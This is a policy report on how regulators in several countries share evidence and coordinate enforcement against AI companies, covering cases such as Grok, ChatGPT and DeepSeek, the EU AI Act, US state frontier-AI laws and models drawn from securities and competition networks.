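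The description fits Grok, but the British, Canadian and European investigations were already under way by then. An authority could sign the statement without opening an investigation, and signing gave it no new powers. The statement can still be useful, because a company that hears the same expectations from 61 authorities will find it harder to claim that the rules were unclear, and a small authority can cite a common position that it could not have negotiated alone. The data protection authorities of the G7 countries had issued a more general statement on generative AI in June 2023.

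Privacy and consumer authorities also meet in a working group of the Global Privacy Assembly. The FTC is a member, and the Dutch consumer authority is an observer. The *Digital Citizen and Consumer Working Group Report* (2025) lists AI as one of the group's two priorities. Between September 2024 and July 2025, the group held four remote meetings and one in person, and surveyed its members about their laws. These activities are not casework, but they may help officials find the right colleague abroad when a case arises.

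The consumer networks have dealt with AI mainly as part of wider work, such as ICPEN's 2026 sweep of influencer advertising. National regulators have pursued cases involving AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. The Garante fined the American developer of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025. Ofcom is investigating Novi, a provider of companion chatbots, over its age checks, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. AI companions would suit coordinated action by the CPC Network because the same app may press users in many countries to keep paying.

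### Pressure without collecting a fine

A company that can ignore a foreign fine may still want to keep its customers in that country. AI regulators have several tools that Svantesson calls "market destroying measures".

The most direct way for a country to put pressure on an AI company is to block its service. Italy's ban on ChatGPT worked quickly because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market. Italy's ban on DeepSeek has put less pressure on the company, which was prepared to say it did not operate in the country. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026.

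Regulators can also act through businesses that a service depends on. In the most serious cases of continuing violations, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block it. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in a whole country, which stops new customers there from downloading it. South Korea's experience with DeepSeek suggests that even a pause in downloads can be enough to get a company to change its terms, if it expects the change to bring its customers back.

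When a company sells to institutions, as Clearview does, authorities can pursue its local customers. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined too. Neither step requires an American court to act. But this approach only works where the company has local customers, and Clearview says it has none in the EU. Europeans can therefore remain in a database that only organisations outside the EU search, and shutting Clearview out of the European market does not protect them. The Dutch authority said it would look into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which might deter them from travelling to Europe.

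A regulator has more options when a company has a local office. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. A company can choose its lead regulator by where it puts its office, but that office also lets the regulator take it to court there. The EU has proposed requiring foreign traders to appoint a representative, which would give regulators some of the same benefit in consumer cases.

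Investors can also add pressure. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. The estimate covered many cases, including private lawsuits, and SpaceX made it before most of the regulators had reached a decision.

### What market pressure costs

Blocking a service stops everyone from using it, including people who have done nothing wrong. Italians who used ChatGPT to write letters or study lost it for several weeks. Blocking X over Grok would also cut people off from news and political argument. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it is unlikely to ask for blocks routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

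Acting through intermediaries carries a different risk. Because a payment firm or app store earns little from any one service, it may drop one at the first official complaint, before anyone has proved a violation. The British system reduces this risk by requiring a court order, which a court can make only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. A request like Berlin's is faster, but it leaves a private company to judge whether the app is illegal.

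Protection also becomes uneven. A company loses more by leaving a large market than a small one, so it may negotiate with the EU but leave a country of two million people. Some improvements apply in only one country, such as DeepSeek's warnings in Italian. But OpenAI uses its filter for personal data in training its current models, so people outside Canada benefit from it too.

Determined users can often get around a block, for example by using a VPN. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them without the app. Blocking the app may keep personal data from going to China, but it does not remove the model from the country's market.

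### The limits of four prominent cases

These cases drew attention because the products were popular, the harm was easy to see, or the regulator acted dramatically, so they do not show how often authorities succeed against AI companies.

These cases don't show which kind of pressure works best. In January 2026, X faced regulators on several continents, two temporary blocks and worldwide publicity within a few weeks, and any of these might have persuaded it to add safeguards. Italy's ban on ChatGPT is better evidence because OpenAI made specific changes soon after a specific order, but it may have been planning some of them already.

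All four companies were also identifiable and offered a product or service that outsiders could examine. Journalists, for example, could watch Grok produce the images. Outsiders could not do the same with a model that a company uses only internally, so these cases are poor evidence of how regulators would handle a dangerous ability in such a model.

Even on compliance, much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The independent audits that X and xAI promised Canada could be more reliable if the auditors can test the safeguards on every version of Grok and the commissioner publishes their findings.

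## What evidence AI regulators can exchange

Most of the regulators that investigated ChatGPT and Grok applied privacy or online safety law, and they relied heavily on what the companies told them. The EU and three American states now have AI-specific laws that require some developers to report serious incidents. The EU's law also lets a regulator demand records and access to a system. Separate rules govern whether an authority in another country may see any of this evidence.

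### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose AI models in the EU, even if they are headquartered elsewhere, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet European rules, enforce much of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

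Legislators expanded the AI Office's role in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it alone supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. It also supervises AI built into a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X. But a national authority would normally supervise a chatbot that a French travel agency built on OpenAI's model.

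Regulators outside the EU will usually have one European counterpart for a popular chatbot. A national authority that suspects such a chatbot of breaking the EU Artificial Intelligence Act can ask the AI Office to step in. *Article 75* of the Act gives the AI Office up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the chatbot is injuring people.

The AI Office can require a company to supply information, give access to its system and explain how it works. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which could preserve evidence in old logs that the company would otherwise delete. Its inspectors may enter business premises only if these are "located in the Union", so they could not search an office in California.

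If a company ignores a formal demand, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, that would be about €1.4 million a day. A company with no assets in Europe might still refuse to pay. Italy never collected its fine from Clearview, according to an Italian regulator quoted in IAPP (2025). But the AI Office can also restrict a product's sale in the EU.

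### Incident reports and the new dates

Under the amended Act, companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office when they involve high-risk systems that the Office supervises. The Office forwards the relevant information to the national authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is located.

However, legislators have postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for purposes such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duty to report incidents in such systems will probably produce few reports before those dates.

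An ordinary chatbot may not count as high-risk even after 2027. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the original Act, places chatbots in a separate category with transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office still receives some information despite the postponement, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to it.

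Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from offering systems that foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the company has reasonable safeguards. The AI Office could now demand evidence of those safeguards in a case like Grok's.

### Sending European evidence abroad

Under Article 78 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only if the two sides have already concluded an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Unlike the American SAFE WEB Act, Article 78 includes no test of whether the two countries prohibit similar practices. But the FTC can accept a certificate of confidentiality for a single request, so it does not need to negotiate an arrangement first.

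A second restriction, which may cause more trouble, is that officials may use information the AI Office collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If a Brazilian consumer authority wanted a chatbot's logs to prove false advertising, the AI Office would struggle to justify sending them. A foreign regulator investigating the same system would have a better chance if its findings could help the AI Office enforce the Act. It would also have to ask promptly, because Article 78 requires authorities to delete data they no longer need.

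The same restriction applies inside the EU. A French consumer authority preparing a case about misleading advertising could not simply use logs that the AI Office had obtained. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have better access because they can request documents from market surveillance authorities for their own work.

Consumer authorities cannot use the CPC Network to enforce the AI Act, because the CPC Regulation covers only the laws listed in its annex. The AI Act is not in the version of the annex published by the European Union (2025), and the July 2026 amendments did not add it. The annex lists the rules on unfair commercial practices, unfair contract terms and digital content, so the French authority could require its Irish counterpart to collect evidence that a company had falsely advertised a chatbot as safe. It could not require evidence merely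 because the company had failed to tell users they were talking to a machine, although that failure might also count as an unfair practice.

Legislators could easily correct this omission by adding the AI Act to the CPC annex while they consider the Commission's proposal for a new CPC Regulation. In 2023, they added the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, both to that annex and to the list of laws under which consumer groups can bring collective lawsuits. They added the AI Act only to the list for collective lawsuits, as DATUREX's *Art. 110 AI Act* shows. A consumer group can therefore sue on behalf of many users over a breach of the AI Act, but public authorities cannot use the CPC network to investigate it.

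### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws aim mainly at catastrophes. All three require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but not to the same kind of office:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
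| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California, New York and Illinois all require an AI developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In each state, only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the law. These details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and, for Illinois, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

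Few consumer cases would produce a critical safety incident report. In California and New York, such an incident usually means somebody was harmed because of a catastrophic risk, a stolen or altered model, or a developer's loss of control over a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition in Illinois is almost identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to a handful of people would probably fall outside these definitions.

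When California receives a report, its officials may send it to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The list includes no foreign authority. Officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sending anything. The law protects employees who tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger, but it does not mention employees who tell a foreign regulator.

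New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" after considering factors such as the incident's severity and the need to coordinate. An official could read "governmental entities" to include a foreign government, but the law leaves this unclear, and a cautious lawyer might advise against that reading.

California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no power to demand chat logs or inspect a model. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the developer keeps the full report and sends the state only a redacted copy. The developer must also publish a redacted copy, which a foreign authority could read without asking anyone. To see the redacted parts, that authority would need to approach the developer or find another authority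 that could compel the developer to disclose them.

Some of these provisions address the funding shortage that authorities described in the OECD's survey. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. A better-funded office is more likely to have staff available to answer requests from abroad, though neither provision is aimed at such requests.

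Congress has not created a federal AI regulator. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to create one, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A federal regulator would be an obvious counterpart for foreign authorities, but it would need a law that clearly allowed it to share a developer's confidential material with them.

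### A network for testing models

In November 2024, governments established the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where DeepSeek is based, is not a member.

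The members changed the name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, where they also made the UK the network's coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower emphasis on the science of testing. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that participants had reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated tests. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, added that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Any government would do the same, but this means other countries should not regard the network as a neutral inspectorate.

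Members can also test models together. IAPP reported that Singapore has run joint exercises with Japan on large language models, partly to influence how other countries test them. If two institutes ask the same model the same questions in different languages and get different results, they learn about both the model and the test. They can share the questions and scoring methods without revealing a company's secrets.

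Confidential results are harder to share because an institute usually needs a developer's agreement to test a model before its release, and the terms may forbid the institute to pass on what it finds. Joining the network does not give an institute the power to demand access, fine a company or delay a release. ICPEN cannot do those things either, but its members are mostly authorities that can open cases at home. Most testing institutes cannot open cases, so they would have to persuade another body to act on their findings. The EU is an exception because its AI Office can both evaluate models and enforce the AI Act.

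A testing institute could still be very useful to a consumer authority that has the power to obtain evidence but nobody who can interpret it. The institute could design a test for the authority to run, without seeing any confidential files.

### The evidence in an AI case

An investigator may need several kinds of material to show that an AI product harmed people and that the company should have prevented it:

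| Evidence | What it can show | Main obstacle to sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the chatbot told a user, and when | Personal data, often about health |
| Incident and complaint records | When the company learned of a problem and what it did | Confidentiality, fear of lawsuits |
| Safety test results | What the company knew before release | Trade secrets, details that could help attackers |
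| Training records | Whether the company's choices made the behaviour more likely | Trade secrets, difficulty of interpretation |
| Access to the model | Whether the behaviour happens again and whether a fix works | Security, withdrawal of the old version |

Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to hand over evidence. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. The distinction matters because a competitor could copy a training method that a company had to publish, but not one that a regulator kept confidential. The criticism seems too broad, however, because Article 78 does provide for confidential exchanges among authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 167* likewise presents confidentiality as a condition for cooperation. A company's fear of leaks is more reasonable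 when several countries hold copies, because a lapse in any one of them could expose the evidence.

Conversation logs contain more personal material than most consumer files because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs. The EU allows personal data to leave its territory only under strict conditions, with additional safeguards for health data, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). An authority could reduce the problem by removing names and sharing only the relevant messages, but a long conversation may still identify someone.

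Safety tests raise a different difficulty because a report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone make one. Authorities can sometimes share the conclusion and keep the method secret, but the recipient then has to trust the testers. National security officials may object even to sharing the conclusion if the test reveals what their own government knows.

A lawyer who receives training records may understand little of them. They can include enormous datasets, code and thousands of experimental results, with no explanation of why the model behaves as it does. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and borrow specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree. A small consumer authority might learn more from an hour with one of those specialists than from the records themselves.

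### A chatbot harms users in France and Brazil

Suppose a California company runs a companion chatbot on its own model and advertises it as safe for people with anxiety. The chatbot persuades several users in France and Brazil to stop taking prescribed medicine, and some end up in hospital. The company has no office in either country and keeps its logs in California.

Users are the quickest source of evidence. They can often copy their own conversations, and French and Brazilian privacy laws let them ask the company for their personal data. With their consent, each authority can examine the chatbot's replies. But a few conversations would not show how often the chatbot gave similar advice or whether the company had ignored warnings.

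The French consumer authority could seek the company's complaint files and a wider set of logs by asking the FTC to share any file it already had or to demand the records under the SAFE WEB Act. The false safety claim would pass the Act's similarity test, but the FTC could still refuse if, for example, it thought too few people were at risk.

Brazil's consumer authority could make the same request, because the SAFE WEB Act does not require a foreign agency to belong to ICPEN. The FTC might be able to collect the evidence once and give it to both countries, if each promised to keep it confidential. The company would then not have to answer similar demands twice. Brazil was still considering an AI law in 2025, according to IAPP, but its authority could base the request on ordinary consumer law.

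France could also go through the AI Office, which could demand the logs directly from the company. The Office would need to suspect a breach of the AI Act, and bad medical advice is not automatically a breach. Investigators might argue that the chatbot had violated the Act's ban on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. Even if they got the logs, the limits on using them would make it difficult to pass them to the French consumer authority or to Brazil.

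California's emergency office would probably have nothing to share, since several hospital admissions would not normally count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The state's Attorney General could still investigate the company under ordinary consumer laws and bring a separate case.

### When the laws do not match

Suppose the company had made no false safety claim, and the French authority instead accused it of failing to complete a risk assessment that European law required. The SAFE WEB Act's similarity test could then block the request. California has a similar law, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not solve the problem because the FTC does not enforce California law.

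A strict rule of dual unlawfulness, like the one Canada's privacy commissioner must follow, would also block the request unless the missing assessment broke the law of the country where the logs were. Under either test, a request based on the harmful advice and misleading advertising has a much better chance than one based on the missing European assessment.

The French authority should therefore describe the injury and deception in its request, and mention the breach of the AI Act only as background. If its evidence shows only that the company missed a filing deadline, it does not have a fraud case, however it words the request.

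### A dangerous capability before anyone is hurt

Suppose instead the company's tests show that its next model could give expert help with making a biological weapon. There are no injured users, no complaints and no incriminating conversations. The important evidence is the test results and access to the unreleased model.

The FTC could help even if there were no victims, but the request would still have to pass the similarity test. If the company had publicly described the model as harmless, that statement could be deceptive. If it had said nothing and was keeping the model inside its laboratory, a consumer authority would have a much weaker case, and Brazil's might not know there was anything to ask about.

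Under SB 53, large developers send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could include worrying test results, but the law's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, and a worrying test result is not necessarily an incident. New York's law does allow its office to share summaries of internal-use assessments, but only with "other governmental entities".

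The AI Office has stronger powers once a company offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it request documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The office might have no authority over a model that the company used only in California. A testing institute could examine such a model if the company agreed, but the institute would have to rely on the company to delay the release.

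Authorities would also have less time. If a decision on the harmful chatbot took four months, more people could be injured, but investigators could still stop the product and study the logs. Once someone has released the weights of a dangerous model, no authority can recall every copy. Regulators would therefore need to agree in advance whom to call, which facts they could share immediately and who could order a delay.

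Article 78's confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An authority might therefore be able to send another government a short warning that a model had failed a serious safety test, even when the full results had to stay secret. That government would have to decide whether to restrict the model based on a conclusion it could not check.

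## Whether the consumer model carries over to AI

AI regulators could join the consumer networks, build a stricter network of their own, or ask governments for something stronger than a network. The choice depends partly on why networks of officials work, which scholars have debated since the 1990s.

### Officials without diplomats

The best-known explanation comes from the American law professor Anne-Marie Slaughter in *The Real New World Order* (1997). She argued that regulators and judges increasingly deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Two agencies can sign a memorandum without negotiating a treaty or asking a legislature to vote on it, which makes the method "fast, flexible, and effective". The promises are not legally binding, but she thought agencies would largely keep them without outside enforcement, because each agency finds it easier to enforce its own law when its partners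 keep to the arrangement. In 1988, for example, a committee of central bankers made a non-binding agreement on how much capital banks should hold, but the members still put it into effect at home.

Slaughter later argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that such a network draws its power from its members' authority at home. Members cannot give one another orders, so they rely on information and persuasion. But once foreign colleagues persuade an official, that official's own agency can demand documents and impose fines. Slaughter acknowledged that she was generalising from clusters of examples.

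Many of those examples come from Kal Raustiala, who studied securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. He found that networks spread rules from strong agencies to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began approaching foreign regulators in the early 1980s. It trained their staff, and if an agency lacked the power to cooperate, the SEC generally asked it to obtain new legislation. Raustiala thought that governments would find it easier to reach formal agreements as their national rules became more alike.

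In his account, rules converge most when one agency dominates the field, as the SEC did in securities. No agency dominates AI this way. The largest developers are mostly American, but the EU's AI Office has broader powers over them than any American AI regulator.

The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier considers these accounts too hopeful. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), an Opinio Juris blog post about a longer article, he argues that regulators answer to people at home, so a banking regulator will resist a common standard that would cost its country's banks money. Diplomats negotiating a treaty could offer that country a trade concession or something else in return, but banking regulators have only banking rules to bargain with. The network therefore weakens the standard, or a powerful country imposes its own. Even after everyone has agreed, a regulator under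 pressure from domestic companies may stop applying the standard properly, and the network cannot make it comply.

Verdier cites the central bankers' agreement, which raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. But banks gradually persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely. Networks did better where every member gained, as when regulators in developed markets helped one another investigate securities fraud.

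The Opinio Juris blog post *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defended networks, arguing that treaties often fail too and that helping countries coordinate is valuable even if a network can do nothing more. But it conceded that the established networks of financial regulators had done very little about the financial crisis then under way. The leaders of the G20 countries had taken charge instead.

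### Both theories and the consumer cases

Consumer authorities have often worked as Slaughter described. In 2008 an alert from the FTC to its Australian counterpart was enough to get a fraudulent shopping site's address disabled, with no diplomats involved. Such a network can operate without a treaty, but it often needs a new statute in each country. The FTC, for instance, could not share compelled evidence from its consumer cases with foreign authorities until the SAFE WEB Act allowed it.

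Verdier's theory helps explain why authorities cooperate most readily against fraud, since no government wants to defend scams such as fake prize draws. His point about domestic pressure also fits the OECD's finding that only about half of countries could provide remedies to foreign victims, who do not vote in the trader's country.

But the consumer networks have hardly faced the problem that worries him most. ICPEN asks its members only to try to help one another, so a government gains little by breaking its word. Authorities that explained why they cooperated so little mostly cited a lack of staff and legal powers, though the OECD's list of possible barriers did not include conflicting national interests. The consumer cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a voluntary network could survive a rule that cost one member's largest companies billions, as some AI rules could.

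### How securities regulators check powers first

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock and other investment markets, requires more of its members than ICPEN does. Before a regulator can sign IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), it must show that its national law allows it to keep the promises in the document. The applicant answers a questionnaire and attaches copies of its laws. A team that includes experienced enforcement officials checks the answers against the laws, and IOSCO tells the applicant in writing which powers it lacks. The applicant can commit to seeking those powers and reapply once it has them.

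A signatory to the memorandum must be able to obtain bank and brokerage records, find out who really owns a company and take statements from witnesses. It must also confirm that secrecy laws should not prevent it from sharing this material. It may not refuse a request because the conduct would be legal in its own country. By contrast, the FTC's consumer memorandum with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority mainly covers practices that both countries prohibit, according to Kastlová.

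IOSCO's memorandum is not legally binding. A signatory can refuse a request on grounds of public interest or "essential national interest", but it must give reasons. IOSCO can remove a signatory that has become unwilling or unable to help.

Only eight regulators signed IOSCO's memorandum on cross-border enforcement cooperation in its first year. Exchanges under it rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 Years of Facilitating Cross-Border Enforcement Cooperation*. By the end of 2024, the memorandum had 130 signatories, which made 6,359 exchanges that year under it and a stricter version. That is about 49 per signatory, although the largest markets probably account for many of them. IOSCO's 2026 work programme lists 131 signatories.

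The FTC, by comparison, shared protected consumer files about ten times a year. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, because one IOSCO exchange may be a simple request for a broker's records, which look much the same everywhere. Still, the number of IOSCO exchanges grew about a hundredfold in 18 years, while the FTC's figure stayed roughly level.

The entry requirement probably contributed to this growth by giving governments a reason to change their laws. *How IOSCO Can Capitalize on the Success of its MMoU* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that, despite sceptics' doubts, many countries did so to let their regulators sign.

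IOSCO also put pressure on members that stayed out. In 2013, when 97 members had signed and 28 had not, it barred non-signatories from nominating candidates for leadership posts and scheduled them to lose their committee seats and then their votes in 2014 (IOSCO, 2013). In the meantime, it offered them technical and political help with new laws and told other members to consider taking precautions with companies from those countries. By 2016, 106 of 124 members had signed. If the penalties persuaded the newcomers, they worked slowly. Belize, which has a large offshore financial industry, was the most recent to join as of IOSCO's May 2026 meeting, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

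The screening covers only legal powers, so a regulator could pass it without enough staff to answer requests. A regulator with all the right powers may also refuse in a politically sensitive case. By 2016 the SEC had been unable to use the memorandum to get audit papers on US-listed Chinese companies from its Chinese counterpart, even though American investors had lost heavily when some of these companies failed. IOSCO's handbook on non-compliance, which sets time limits for dealing with it, took effect only in October 2024.

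Stricter requirements also reduce membership. In 2017 IOSCO introduced the stricter version, the enhanced memorandum. Its signatories can obtain and share telephone and internet records and audit papers, and compel people to attend interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025. Applications had arrived so slowly that IOSCO set up a working group to find out why. An AI network that required its members to have access to chatbot logs and model tests would probably start small too.

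### Why merging companies sign waivers

Competition authorities, which review mergers and investigate price-fixing cartels, share confidential evidence mainly through waivers, according to Kastlová. Some countries have information gateways but seldom use them, especially when a waiver is possible. The FTC publishes a model waiver, which it says greatly reduces negotiating time.

Companies sign waivers most often in merger cases because they want a quick decision so they can complete the deal. In 2012 the FTC encouraged merging companies to consider whether a waiver was in their interest. A company that has fixed prices has much less reason to help investigators in several countries share information, and OECD (2013) found that waivers were less widespread in cartel cases. This may partly explain why, according to the OECD, most cooperation between competition authorities concerns mergers,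 followed by cartels.

If a company will not consent, some competition authorities can still exchange certain confidential information under a "second-generation" agreement, a binding agreement between their governments. Some competition agreements, such as those the United States has with Canada and Israel, also provide for one authority to take testimony or conduct searches for the other. Even so, each side may consider its national interests before it helps, and the agreements do not override national secrecy laws. Competition authorities have some of the most developed arrangements of any regulators, but the foreword to the *OECD/ICN Report on International Co-operation in Competition Enforcement* (2021) still called for removing legal barriers.

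Unless an AI developer needs regulators' approval, it lacks the reason merging companies have to let regulators share their information. If several countries had to approve a new model before its release, each week of delay would cost the developer money, so it would want their regulators to share one set of test results. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California, New York and Illinois generally require a developer to wait for approval.

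Without that pressure, a developer still has modest reasons to sign. Answering one set of questions takes less work than answering five, and a good result from several governments' testers could reassure business customers. But once a chatbot has injured people, its developer is in much the same position as a cartel member, because every authority that sees the evidence may bring another case.

Waivers for AI would also need different terms. A merger review ends, whereas a developer may update its model every few weeks, so permission to share tests of one version might not cover the next. Regulators could encourage developers to consent by naming the authorities that would see the material, limiting how they could use it and promising a decision by a fixed date. A developer would probably still refuse if one of the governments involved supported a rival company.

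### Extending the networks that exist

The easiest option is to give more AI work to existing networks. Consumer authorities in 70 countries already belong to ICPEN, and they can act against a misleading chatbot without a new AI law, as Italy's authority did with DeepSeek. Officials who have worked together on subscription traps know whom to contact about a companion app. Cloned voices, false endorsements and misleading chatbots are harming people now, and a new treaty could take many years.

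Existing networks would need some changes. ICPEN excludes product safety, so its members would have to widen its remit or work with another network to handle cases where a chatbot injures someone. Most members would also need help from a testing institute.

A more serious objection is that adding AI to ICPEN's work would not change what its members owe one another. A busy authority could still give a foreign request the lowest priority. That would be tolerable if the request concerned a misleading advertisement, but not if it concerned evidence that a widely used chatbot was encouraging suicide.

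### A network with an entrance test and binding duties

A stricter network could combine IOSCO's check on legal powers with the EU consumer network's duty to answer requests. To join, an AI regulator would have to show that it could compel a developer to hand over test results, incident reports and logs, and that it could keep this material confidential and share it with other members. After joining, it would have to answer requests by a deadline or give a permitted reason for refusing.

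Supporters of an entrance test could cite IOSCO's experience. The test would give a regulator a good argument for its parliament, because one new law would open up evidence from every other member. The network could begin without worldwide agreement, as IOSCO's did with eight signatories. The test would also address a common complaint among consumer and data protection authorities that many of them lack the legal power to cooperate.

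But the members of an AI network would benefit less equally than securities regulators do. American securities regulators gain a great deal from the exchange because they need records from small countries where fraudsters hide money. In AI, most of the important evidence is in the few countries where the largest developers are based, so the United States would receive many more requests than it made.

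The United States might still join an AI enforcement network, to spare its companies conflicting demands or to learn about attacks that began abroad. But it has no federal AI regulator to represent it, and California's emergency office could not qualify if members had to share incident reports with foreign authorities.

Binding duties would also make some governments less willing to join. IOSCO attracted more than 100 signatories with a memorandum that lets them refuse requests on grounds of national interest. An AI network without that exception might lose the countries whose evidence matters most, but with it, those countries could refuse requests in the most serious cases. A reasonable compromise would be to allow refusals on national security grounds but require the refusing government to explain them to the other members, which would at least make frequent refusals embarrassing.

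### An international body for the most capable models

Some researchers think the most capable AI models require an international institution. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. A country would qualify if its oversight of AI developers met an agreed standard. Other countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries the specialised chips AI developers need.

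The proposal borrows from aviation, where countries license their own airlines and an international organisation audits how well they do it. It also resembles IOSCO's treatment of members that had not signed its memorandum, but the penalties are much heavier. Those members could lose their votes, while a country without an AI certificate could lose export markets and access to chips. If governments actually imposed these penalties, they would largely answer Verdier's objection that networks cannot make their members comply.

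In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues distinguished four jobs an international institution might do: building scientific consensus, setting standards and perhaps monitoring compliance, widening access to advanced AI, and conducting safety research. Separating them is useful because governments may agree to one and refuse another. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which can do some consensus-building but cannot inspect developers.

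Aaron Scher and colleagues went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some research. Inspectors would verify the limits partly by tracking advanced chips and their use. The best argument for such an agreement is that one country's mistake with a sufficiently dangerous model could harm people everywhere, including those in countries with excellent regulators.

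All these plans depend on checks that governments may be unable or unwilling to carry out. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a machine part whether an uncertified AI model helped design it. Chips are easier to count, but inspectors would also need to know what a data centre was doing with them. Governments could also misuse certification, for example by denying a rival a certificate to protect their own companies.

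Institutions with very broad membership, such as the United Nations, often become rigid and inactive, according to the defence of networks in Opinio Juris. The United States, which has the most large AI developers, may also not want a treaty on AI. Slaughter notes that it favoured an informal network for competition policy because it disagreed with important trading partners about the rules and had much to lose in multilateral negotiations, and the same reasons could apply to AI.

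### Which problems suit which institution

Governments can combine these options. Slaughter (2004), in *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks*, expected networks to work alongside traditional international organisations and even inside them. Governments could therefore give each institution the AI problems that suit it.

A consumer authority that acts on complaints about a subscription trap can still protect later customers, but the first complaint about an AI model that helped someone make a dangerous pathogen might come after an outbreak. To act earlier, an AI regulator would need regular information about unreleased models, which joining ICPEN would not provide.

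The small number of leading AI developers makes oversight easier in some ways. Consumer authorities often have to find out who runs a website before they can act, whereas the developers of the most capable AI models are already known. A few dozen specialists could follow each leading company closely, and several countries could share the cost.

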